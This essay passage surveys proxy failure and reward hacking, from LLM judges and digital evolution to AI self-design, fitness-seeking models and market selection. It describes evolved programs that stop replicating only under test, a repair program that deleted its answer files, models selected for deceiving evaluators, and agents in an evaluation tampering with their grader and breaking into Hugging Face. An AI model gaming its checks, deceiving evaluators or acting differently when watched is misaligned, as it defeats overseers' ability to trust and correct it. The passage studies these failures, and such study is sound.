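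Li and Shi compared fixed rules with a judge that was the same language model as the one being trained. In simulated customer-service tasks, the judge flagged every violation that the rules flagged, and about 6 per cent of the violations it flagged were false. Training against the rules reduced violations to 0.38 per task, compared with 0.94 when training against the judge. Task success was also higher with the rules, but the reported average of 0.33 and standard deviation of 0.47 are what one successful run and two complete failures would produce.

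Li and Shi also tried a judge on an airline's customer-service tasks, where it had to recognise failures to do what the customer wanted. It detected these failures much better than hand-written rules did, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when the judge provided the reward, the model's performance fell from 0.01 to zero, while a reward for the final outcome raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. A judge that is good at finding mistakes may therefore still be a poor source of reward. Li and Shi conclude that a model will learn to game a judge of this kind, but their figures show only that the model learned almost nothing from it, which could also happen if the judge's feedback was too inaccurate to learn from.

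### How far success reaches

An objective is its own criterion when the check covers everything the developer wants and the system cannot interfere with the check. Winning at Go and proving an exact formal statement can qualify. Software tests qualify if they cover every input that matters. For example, 12 tests are enough for a program that converts the names of the months into numbers, if it will never receive any other input and the developer does not care how it works. A learned judge qualifies only if its approval is the developer's actual goal, which is rare.

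Cannell was too quick to call such cases uninteresting. A system that could formally prove difficult theorems would be valuable even if it could do nothing else, because mathematicians have many questions they want answered. But he was right that most of what people want from AI systems is different. Even a reliable check of the result can miss harm that the system does along the way. In Li and Shi's experiments with command-line tasks, a small model rewarded only for the outcome took an average of 3.71 harmful actions per task. Adding a penalty for such actions reduced this to 0.66, with no clear change in the success rate, which was around 10 per cent in both cases.

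A developer can add rules like these for every kind of harm that a program can recognise, but the rules do not define what the task is meant to achieve. In the airline tasks, a program could check whether the airline's policy allowed a change to a booking. Training with such rules never did better on average than training on the outcome alone, because the remaining difficulty was identifying which permitted changes the customer wanted.

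## Survival as a criterion for artificial systems

A designer who cannot say what a customer wants could try specifying no objective. Evolution produced animals without a reward function, and a computer can run the same kind of process, in which programs copy themselves with random changes, some disappear, and the rest keep copying. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with the more common way of evolving programs for engineering, in which a researcher writes a formula to score each program and breeds from the highest scorers. This formula, called a fitness function, is a proxy reward. The open-ended process has no such formula, and programs compete for scarce resources such as memory and processor time.

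### Tierra and Avida

The biologist Thomas Ray described an early system of this kind, Tierra, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, a paper from the early 1990s. He started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, in a memory that held about 60,000 instructions. Programs took turns on the processor. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, the system deleted programs to make room, usually the older ones, though it deleted programs that made many errors sooner. It also flipped bits at random, so some copies differed from their parents.

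Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One mutation made a program miscalculate its own length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying code. They could still reproduce by running a neighbour's, because Tierra let programs read and run one another's code but not overwrite it. Programs that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by parasites that got past the resistance. Other programs then took over the parasites' processor time to copy themselves, and drove the parasites to extinction.

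A parasite of this kind depends on its neighbours' code, but its copies exist just as theirs do, so it does not exploit a gap between a proxy and survival. Ray was also not trying to produce any particular behaviour in the programs, and he thought selection by a researcher's formula could never be as creative as natural selection.

He specified no reward, but like any designer he still had to choose an environment, and his choice influenced which programs won. When every program got equal processor time, selection favoured short programs because they take less time to copy. When longer programs got more than their proportional share, selection favoured length, and in one run programs grew to more than 23,000 instructions.

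Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created a similar system, Avida, in 1993. According to *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, an experiment normally starts with one program of 100 instructions on a grid of 60 by 60 cells. Each new copy goes into a neighbouring cell and replaces whatever was there, so the fastest-copying programs spread. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* describes how researchers can also define tasks, such as adding two numbers, and give extra processor time to programs that perform them. These programs then copy themselves faster.

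### Playing dead

Ofria was using such organisms to study how life copes with high mutation rates. An organism could spread because it withstood harmful mutations or because it performed tasks that earned processor time. To separate the two effects, he tried to prevent replication from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

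Replication rates stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They appeared not to replicate in the test, then replicated quickly in the main environment. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as the main one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task on a share *q* of occasions passes one test with probability 1 − *q* and then gains speed in proportion to *q*. Its expected gain is therefore proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is greatest when *q* is one half. More testing would reduce this gain but not eliminate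 it. If Ofria had tested each mutant ten times and deleted any that performed the task even once, the best share would have been 1/11, and the expected gain would have fallen from 25 per cent of the full advantage to 3.5 per cent.

He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

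The gap in this experiment appeared when Ofria added a purpose and a measure of it. He wanted replication in the main environment to stay no faster than before, but he measured it elsewhere. For the organisms, the test was one more hazard to survive, like the birds that hunt a moth. Those that stopped replicating under test did survive, but Ofria's measurement was wrong. The organisms were short programs with no knowledge of an experimenter, so the behaviour required no intention to deceive. The final remedy worked because it dealt with replication in the main environment, which Ofria could observe directly, whereas few developers can observe their target directly.

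### Staying alive in video games

Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get useful behaviour from survival alone. Each organism was a small neural network that played a game or controlled a simulated robot. The organisms lived in a row of cells, and at every step each had some chance of placing a mutated copy of itself in a neighbouring cell if it was empty. An organism disappeared when it met the game's condition for death, so those that lived longer tended to leave more copies.

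In the simplest task, an organism had to balance a pole on a moving cart and died if the pole tipped too far. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 steps on average. After about 300 organisms, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled all 32 cells. Selection then stopped, because no organism died to free a cell. A survival threshold can thus limit optimisation pressure without anyone deciding when to stop.

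Other games showed how far survival can be from what a player wants:

- In Pong, an organism died if its opponent scored. The survivors found a position for the paddle that made the opponent return the ball to the same place every time, so the rally never ended and nobody won.
- In Space Invaders, the game ended when the last alien died, and the organism's life ended with it. The survivors shot every alien but one and dodged its fire.
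- In a boxing game, an organism died if it fell behind on points, but winning also ended the fight. Organisms that won quickly gave way to ones that stayed just far enough ahead and waited for the clock to run out.

Schmidgall and Hays then changed Pong so that the organisms had to score points regularly or starve, and the organisms evolved to score without ever losing a point. In a tank game, organisms that only had to avoid death drove around aimlessly. Once they also had to destroy enemy tanks to eat, they destroyed a median of 102 per game.

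The paper describes all this as behaviour without "any notion of reward or objectives". That description fits the endless rally better than the starving Pong player. Food for points is a reward a researcher chose, although an organism gains nothing by scoring more than it needs. Such a reward can also have gaps. A robot arm that had to touch a series of targets to get food evolved to whirl in a circle, sweeping through every possible target position. It moved slowly and precisely only after Schmidgall and Hays made movement use energy.

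The researchers reported the first solution they obtained for each task rather than choosing the strangest, but one solution per task cannot show how often each behaviour would evolve. They also found that some environments were difficult to solve or hard to express in terms of survival and death. A population of simulated walkers repeatedly collapsed, and sometimes went extinct, until the researchers allowed mutations in only 10 per cent of copies.

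### Wild and domesticated AI

The Pong experiment illustrates the main objection to using survival as a criterion for AI, which is that a survival test may have no gap and still favour behaviour that nobody wants. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a much larger claim of this kind in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, later versions retain traits of earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others. Competition between companies and between armed forces would then favour systems that spread well, and he expected these to be selfish and willing to deceive.

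The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less like natural selection in the wild. They compared the development of AI to domestication, in which people with foresight decide which animals breed. Wolves had to compete for food and mates, whereas people could breed dogs for docility. Developers and customers could likewise choose obedient AI systems, even in a fiercely competitive market. They did agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

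The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what will do the selecting. Hendrycks thinks competition will leave developers little choice, while Boudry and Friederich think human preferences will continue to determine which systems spread. The dispute was still open in 2026. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites several contributions from that year, including one by Boudry, on how important it is for people to keep their influence over the selecting environment.

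Domestication is a counterexample to the claim that selection must produce selfish systems. It does not show that selecting for obedience will produce obedient systems, because breeders can select only for what they can observe. Ofria had complete control over which organisms lived, and he still bred organisms that behaved differently under test than outside it.

### Programs that design their successors

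Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a case between the wild and the farm, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each system's successors receive. This allocation is the system's fitness. If *fₘ* is the fitness of program *m* and *Qₙₘ* is the probability that *m* designs program *n*, the amount of *n* in the next generation is

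*yₙ*(*t* + 1) = Σ *Qₙₘ* *fₘ* *yₘ*(*t*),

summed over all parents *m*. People control *f* but not *Q*. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system might design something quite unlike itself, so Harris assumes that the process never returns to an earlier program. The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and systems that change their designs in response to what other systems or people do.

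In this model fitness does not have to rise, because a successful program can design poor successors. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line leads 3 to 2 after one generation but trails 3 to 4 after two, and the gap then at least doubles each generation. Long-term success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the long-run geometric mean of the average fitness in each generation of descendants.

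Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness already reached while other lineages keep changing.

High fitness is good for people only if the fittest programs are useful. Harris shows that if average usefulness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches the average for programs of the highest fitness. That average may be low, as in extremal Goodhart, where performance on the goal falls as the metric rises. If a single bad program could do unlimited damage, expected usefulness could fall without limit even while almost every program had nearly the highest fitness.

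Deception makes this more likely. Harris finds that if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness on top of real capability, evolution selects for both. Suppose two programs that copy themselves faithfully both have a capability of 5, and one gains another 1 in fitness by deception. The ratio of its copies to the honest program's grows by a fifth each generation, so it goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 50 generations. A program with a capability of 4 that gained 3 by deception would displace both, although it is the least capable of the three.

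Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. This would stop programs from gaining fitness by flattering an evaluator, but it would not remove other gaps. Ofria's test was objective, since a computer measured the replication rate. Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one project, GenProg scored candidate repairs by comparing their output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score.

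### Copies that share a risk

Brennan and colleagues study how selection affects an agent that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send someone a confidential document. In their model, many copies of the agent face the same situation in each generation. The environment then rewards either completing the task or obeying the rule, and it rewards the same action for every copy. Only the copies that took that action reproduce.

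Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80 per cent of generations. A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of reproducing, but if all copies do so, the whole lineage dies the first time the environment rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average. If a share *f* of the copies chooses the task, each copy that succeeds produces *m* more, and the environment rewards the task with probability *p*, then the lineage's long-run growth rate is

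log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is greatest when *f* equals *p*, so the best lineage sends 80 per cent of its copies to the task and 20 per cent to conduct. A lineage that sends 99 per cent to the task falls behind the best one by about 35 per cent per generation in the long run. The result depends on the shared risk, because if each copy faced an independent draw, always choosing the task would be best for the lineage too.

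The paper compares three kinds of agent. The first always completes the task. It does best in a sandbox, an artificial environment where a program rewards only completion, but it dies out among people who sometimes reward conduct. The second gives task and conduct fixed weights, so a sufficiently valuable task outweighs any rule, even one that people never want it to break. The third learns how often people reward each action in each type of situation, and its behaviour converges on those frequencies. Brennan and colleagues call this convergence socialisation.

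Later training can undo socialisation. Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to send the document or withhold it, and people then reward withholding it 100 times in a row. Under the paper's learning rule, the chance of sending it falls to 1 in 102. If the agent then moves to a sandbox that rewards only sending, the chance rises to almost 10 per cent after 10 rounds and to one half after 100. More experience with people slows full reversal, but violations become common long before it is complete. An agent that forgets old experience is even more vulnerable. A built-in prohibition would prevent violations but could make a mistaken rule permanent. Experiments with small neural networks illustrated these effects, but Brennan and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

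They acknowledge that an agent learns whatever its environment rewards, which may not be what people ought to value. In the formula, *p* includes mistaken rewards as well as deserved ones. Suppose that sending the document is always wrong, but that in 5 per cent of generations reviewers miss the breach and reward it. The fastest-growing lineage will then send the document 5 per cent of the time, so matching the environment more closely makes its behaviour worse.

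### Aiming at selection

An organism in Tierra can spread without representing copying as a goal. In *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers AI systems that do have such a goal. A familiar worry is that an AI system might come to want high reward for its own sake. Mallen places this in a family of motives that also includes wanting training to reinforce one's actions and wanting to be deployed. In all of them, the system aims to be selected. Such motives could plausibly emerge from training because a system with them will try to do whatever training favours in every environment it meets.

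Human use of contraception is some evidence against this prediction. But people learned about natural selection only after evolution had shaped their desires, whereas a language model can learn from its training texts how developers train and choose models.

Brennan and colleagues describe a security evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages through a shared system, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the program that graded them, rather than at doing the tasks. Agents whose goal was to be selected might well act this way. But the investigators also recorded refusals and help that brought the helper no benefit, and Brennan and colleagues caution that the observations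 do not show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

If fitness-seeking systems exist, their good behaviour under selection is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. Ofria's organisms evolved a response to one fixed set of inputs, and he could defeat it by changing the inputs. But a system that aimed to be selected could look for any difference between a test and ordinary use, including ones that had never appeared in training.

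### Survival by approval

When people decide which AI systems to keep, they have a purpose and rely on a signal of whether a system serves it. Natural selection has neither. Suppose a company runs several versions of an assistant and deletes those that attract the most complaints. One version makes 2 mistakes in every 1,000 answers and points out both. Another makes 10, but explains its answers so confidently that users notice only 1. If users complain about every mistake they know of, the company will delete the first version, even though it makes fewer mistakes. Unlike a death in the wild, the deletion is caused by a signal about the quality of the answers, and that signal can be wrong. Survival here measures users' approval, which is a proxy for what the company wants.

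This applies to domestication and to both of the 2026 models, because in each case people's decisions, or tests people designed, determine which systems reproduce. The gap disappears only if people stop choosing, and then they have no reason to expect systems that do what they want. Ray could accept this because he was curious about what would evolve. He ran Tierra on a simulated computer with its own machine language, partly because self-copying programs that evolved on real machines might have been hard to eradicate.

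People can select candidates themselves instead of writing a fitness function. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) discusses interactive evolutionary computation, in which a person looks at the candidates in each generation and picks the parents of the next. The person may notice a problem, such as a broken vase, that a fitness function would not penalize. But the work soon becomes monotonous and exhausting, so researchers either divide it among many people or train a model to predict which candidates a person would pick, in which case survival depends on the model's predictions.

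## Slow real outcomes that correct fast proxies

A model that predicts people's choices will sometimes be wrong, but its mistakes may do little harm if a later test exposes them. A racehorse breeder who picks foals by the shape of their legs also makes mistakes, but gradually learns from the races which ideas about legs to give up. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a general account of how slow outcomes correct fast proxies.

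In Branwen's account, many systems learn at two levels. The inner level guides everyday decisions with a fast proxy, such as a firm's number of daily users, which gives plenty of feedback but may mislead. The outer level is a slow test by real outcomes, such as death, bankruptcy or defeat, that eliminates systems whose proxies mislead them too badly. Branwen calls this outer test "uncheatable". If that is right, a proxy can have exploitable gaps, as long as the outer test keeps removing the proxies whose gaps do the most damage.

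### One bit for a billion decisions

The outer test cannot guide every decision by itself because it provides so little information. Branwen imagines running a business and learning only whether it goes bankrupt. Over many years, managers decide which shops to rent, whom to hire and what to advertise, and the people they hire make further decisions. The outcome carries at most one bit of information, or a billionth of a bit per decision if there are a billion decisions. It carries less when bankruptcy is rare, with an average of 0.29 bits if one firm in 20 fails.

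No single firm could learn from bankruptcy which of its decisions were good, so the only general method is to compare many firms. Suppose a way of hiring lowers the chance of bankruptcy from 50 to 49 per cent. Even with 20,000 firms that use it and 20,000 that don't, the expected difference in bankruptcy rates is only twice its standard error. A shop, by contrast, might learn from its sales figures within weeks which of two advertisements sells more, although that advertisement may annoy customers in the long run.

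Branwen finds the same problem in a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote to play Pong. In Karpathy's explanation, the program plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. It reinforces all 2,400 decisions from the games it won and discourages all 17,600 from the games it lost, including any excellent ones. These errors average out only over many games. Karpathy's program played roughly 200,000 before it was slightly better than its computer opponent.

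Branwen also treats pain as an outer test, which operates within a single life. Pain makes it hard to carry out a plan that involves running on a broken leg. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy, tried to give patients who could not feel pain a substitute for it. His gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and gave warnings, but the patients ignored them. When Brand added electric shocks, patients switched the system off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. The learner must therefore be unable to disable the outer test.

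### Searching for the best reward

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested which inner reward does best under a given outer criterion, which they called fitness. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that leads a learning agent to the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

In one experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave these rewards:

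| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst. Fitness was highest when the penalty for a hungry agent was 0.04 per step. Some functions made quenching thirst so rewarding that the agent did not eat often enough.

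Even the best reward function had an exploitable gap. An agent that ate twice in every 100 steps and was thirsty for most of the others would lose between 3 and 4 points of reward. If it instead stood by the water and never ate, it would lose only about 1 point, so switching would raise its reward while its fitness fell to zero. The gap did not matter because the agents learned to travel between food and water, which earned far more than either strategy.

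Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, reported a more extreme case. A simulated bird searched three corridors for a worm it could see only on reaching it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, one that moved at random ate 60.5, and one with the best reward function ate 408.7. The bird's model of the world wrongly predicted food where it had found food before, so a bird rewarded only for eating got stuck. The best reward function gave reward mainly for actions the bird had not taken recently, which kept it searching.

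The researchers attribute such results to the agents' limits. An agent with a long enough life, complete information and a suitable learning method could learn the best behaviour from fitness alone. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, also describe well-chosen rewards as a partial remedy for limited computing power. An ultimate criterion can therefore be a poor signal to learn from directly, even when a designer has access to it.

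The experiments do not show that we can use slow outcomes to find good proxies with little computation. Singh and colleagues tried thousands of candidates in simulation, where they could measure fitness exactly. In the food and water experiment, simulating just one lifetime for each reward function would take 243 million steps in total, and they averaged over many lifetimes.

### Capture the flag

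In 2018 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind combined the two levels in one system. They trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III. Within each match, an agent learned from internal rewards for events that earned points, such as capturing a flag. Between matches, an evolutionary process replaced agents that did badly with mutated copies of better ones. Mutations could change the size of the reward for each kind of event, so selection for winning gradually adjusted the internal rewards.

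Branwen explains that both levels were useful because a win or a loss provides almost no information about any one of the thousands of decisions in a match, whereas points arrive often enough to learn from. But an agent trained only on points might lose by collecting many for itself while neglecting its team. DeepMind reported that the trained agents won more often than the human players in a tournament with 40 people.

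The game suited this method unusually well because winning was all the researchers wanted from the agents, each match took only minutes, and a loss wasted only computing time. Developers of a tutor or a medical assistant have no such measure of success, so researchers have proposed several substitutes.

### Repairing a reward from human comparisons

Developers can ask people to compare the system's behaviour with an alternative. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which first appeared in October 2025, describes a method that adds a learned correction to a proxy reward written by a person. An agent trains on the proxy, and people compare records of its behaviour with records from a reference policy, which can be a simple existing procedure. The correction changes the proxy only where it disagrees with people's choices, and tends to lower the reward for the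 worse behaviour rather than raise it for the better. The agent then trains on the corrected proxy, and the cycle repeats.

The main theorem about reward hacking concerns any round in which the agent's policy does not change. The policy is then at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The theorem assumes that:

- people compare every possible record from one policy with every possible record from the other;
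- they make no mistakes, and judge each record by how far its decisions fell short of the best available ones;
- the corrected reward agrees with all their choices, and training finds the best policy for that reward.

A policy that is best under the corrected reward scores at least as high as the reference under that reward. The corrected reward is consistent with every comparison, so the policy cannot have lost any comparison with the reference.

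The guarantee covers only those two policies. The cleaning robot with the small battery has a proxy that counts rooms, so it cleans the attic and bedroom (together worth 2.5) instead of the kitchen (worth 3). If the reference policy cleans only the bedroom, worth 1.5, people will correctly prefer what the robot does. That preference agrees with the proxy, so the correction stays at zero, and the robot's policy satisfies the theorem even though it neglects the kitchen. Comparison with a reference policy that cleaned the kitchen would have exposed the mistake.

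In tests on four simulated tasks, the method ended up matching or beating every alternative the researchers tried, and its policies beat the reference policy in all four. However, the comparisons came from a program instead of people. The program generated them from the true reward, with some random errors. In the blood glucose task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse. The paper also proves limits on how much reward a more exploratory version loses while it learns, but the experiments did not use that version.

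The ultimate criterion here is human judgement, which a learner can influence. The simulated agents could not influence the program that compared them, but a chatbot can learn to make a bad answer look good to people, who would then approve the behaviour that the repair should have corrected.

### The stated reward as evidence

A system can also treat its reward function as a clue to what the designer wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this in 2017 and called it inverse reward design. Their method assumes that the designer chose a reward that works well in the environments the designer had in mind. Of the many possible true rewards, it gives more weight to those under which the chosen reward would lead to good behaviour in those environments.

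Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a town without ice and sets a penalty of 1 per metre of road. The reward function has no penalty for ice because the designer never thought about it. A robot that took the function literally would treat ice as harmless. Under inverse reward design, the robot infers that the missing penalty is no evidence that ice is safe, because any penalty for ice would have led to the same behaviour in the test town.

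The robot's next move depends on its attitude to risk. If the penalty for ice is equally likely to be 0, 5 or 10 per metre, crossing 2 metres incurs a penalty of 10 on average and 20 at worst. A detour that adds 12 metres of road incurs a penalty of 12. A robot that minimised the average penalty would cross the ice, while one that minimised the worst-case penalty would take the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the second, more cautious kind of planning.

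The system still aims at the designer's intention, which it infers and never observes. It cannot influence a reward written before training, which is an advantage over asking for approval. But nothing later checks the inference, and the inference fails if the reward was already bad in the environment it was written for. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored well on the course OpenAI was using. A system that assumed OpenAI had chosen the score competently would take this as evidence that OpenAI wanted boats to circle.

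### Several proxies at once

In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) respond to John and colleagues' article on proxy failure by proposing to rely on a varied and changing population of proxies. They argue from examples, not new experiments. In one example, separate brain circuits pursue food, water and mates, and other circuits arbitrate between them. Each goal is an imperfect proxy for fitness, but pursuing them together serves fitness better than pursuing any one to excess. On this view, addiction occurs when the system gets stuck on a single goal.

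Their example from computing is a population of programs that play rock, paper, scissors against one another. If all of them always play rock, a mutant that always plays paper will take over, and scissors will then displace paper. The population cycles through the three moves without improving. In a diverse population, a program has to cope with many opponents at once. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also think that proxies need time apart to become different, so they warn against constant communication and against concentrating intelligence in one AI system.

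Combining proxies helps more when they make different mistakes. Suppose ten proxies each equal the target plus an error with a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten has an error variance of 0.1. If half of each error's variance comes from a mistake that all ten share, the variance of the average's error is 0.55, and adding more proxies cannot bring it below 0.5. Ten language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes.

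Any fixed rule for combining the scores is also a proxy, and a system can search for its gaps. A diverse, changing set of proxies avoids this only if an outer criterion determines which ones to keep. In the brain, natural selection has shaped the circuits that arbitrate among them. In DeepMind's game, the internal rewards that survived were those that led to wins.

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) simulated a population that revises its proxies without an explicit measure of success. Each simulated animal inherits from its mother a set of reward weights and an expectation of how much reward each will bring. It adjusts both based on its own experience before passing them on. The populations gave up a harmful behaviour that was initially rewarding and increased a beneficial one. Survival was the only outer test, which suited Bailey's aim of modelling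 animals but would not suit a developer with a different aim.

### Rewards from the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, propose rewarding AI systems for measurable consequences instead of human ratings. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Silver and Sutton object that human raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a system trained on their ratings cannot discover good ideas that the raters fail to appreciate.

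Silver and Sutton's proposal also has two levels. A user states a goal, and a neural network turns measurements from the environment into a reward for that goal. The user's feedback then adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could notice something going wrong and correct a bad reward in time, before a system told to make paperclips used up the Earth. They do not claim that this is guaranteed to work.

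Such rewards would expose many answers that sound right but fail in use, but they would still be proxies. A health assistant rewarded for a lower resting heart rate could recommend beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, to people who needed exercise. Their heart rates would fall without making them any fitter, and they would have to notice the problem themselves. The outermost test in this proposal is therefore the user's satisfaction, not the environment, and a system that talks to the user every day has many opportunities to influence that satisfaction.

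### Three conditions, tested on markets

An outer test can correct a faulty proxy only if it tracks the target, acts before the exploit has spread, and leaves enough survivors to learn from the failure. Branwen's main example, competition between firms, can fail each of these conditions.

Bankruptcy tests whether a firm can pay its debts. Suppose a factory saves 2 million pounds a year by dumping waste that costs its neighbours 5 million. The saving helps the factory survive, and a cleaner competitor may go bankrupt. The market would then have correctly selected the more profitable firm, but against the neighbours' wishes. Firms can also influence the test. Branwen notes that large firms often last because they are monopolies or have captured their regulators, and a big enough firm may persuade a government to rescue it.

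A pass-fail test also leaves some bad proxies uncorrected. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that for living things, persistence is a threshold to meet and not a quantity to maximise. The same is true of solvency. A firm with a profit margin of 20 per cent can waste almost that much of its revenue on meeting useless internal targets and stay solvent, so bankruptcy will not correct those targets.

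The speed of correction matters because an exploit can be rewarded before it fails. Branwen observes that a large company such as the American retailer Sears may take decades to fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of lenders start making risky loans, which earn fees at once and cause losses six years later. If the number of lenders making such loans doubles every year, 64 per cent will be making them when the first losses arrive. Something similar happened with American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

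A successful firm is much harder to copy than a profitable kind of loan. Branwen points out that firms vary and markets select among them, but firms cannot replicate. A new division seldom inherits what made its parent company good. Bankruptcy removes some bad firms without multiplying the best ones, so Branwen expects it to maintain a baseline or bring modest improvement at most. A market may therefore spread simple exploits faster than it spreads the habits that would prevent them.

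Shareholders can judge performance sooner by using the share price, and Branwen suggests there may be no better basis for chief executives' pay. But a share price reflects what investors believe about a firm, and a chief executive can mislead them. Speeding up the outer test in this way turns it back into a proxy that the learner, here the chief executive, can influence.

Whether failures are survivable depends on how many happen at once. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given decade. If their risks are independent, about ten will fail, and the other 90 can take over their customers and avoid their mistakes. If all 100 hold the same kind of loan, there may be a 10 per cent chance that they all fail at once. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but in the second the market can lose everything that selection had preserved. Many copies of one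 AI model would share the same faults, so they could also fail together.

Each failure also harms someone, often not the firm that made the mistake. Branwen quotes the historian Thomas Carlyle, who praised bankruptcy for putting an end to every falsehood but regretted that the loss usually fell on the poorest. The tutoring program that supplies answers instead of hints has the same problem. A test of its pupils after ten years would track the target and might put the company out of business, but by then the program could have taught millions of children, who would not get those years of schooling back.
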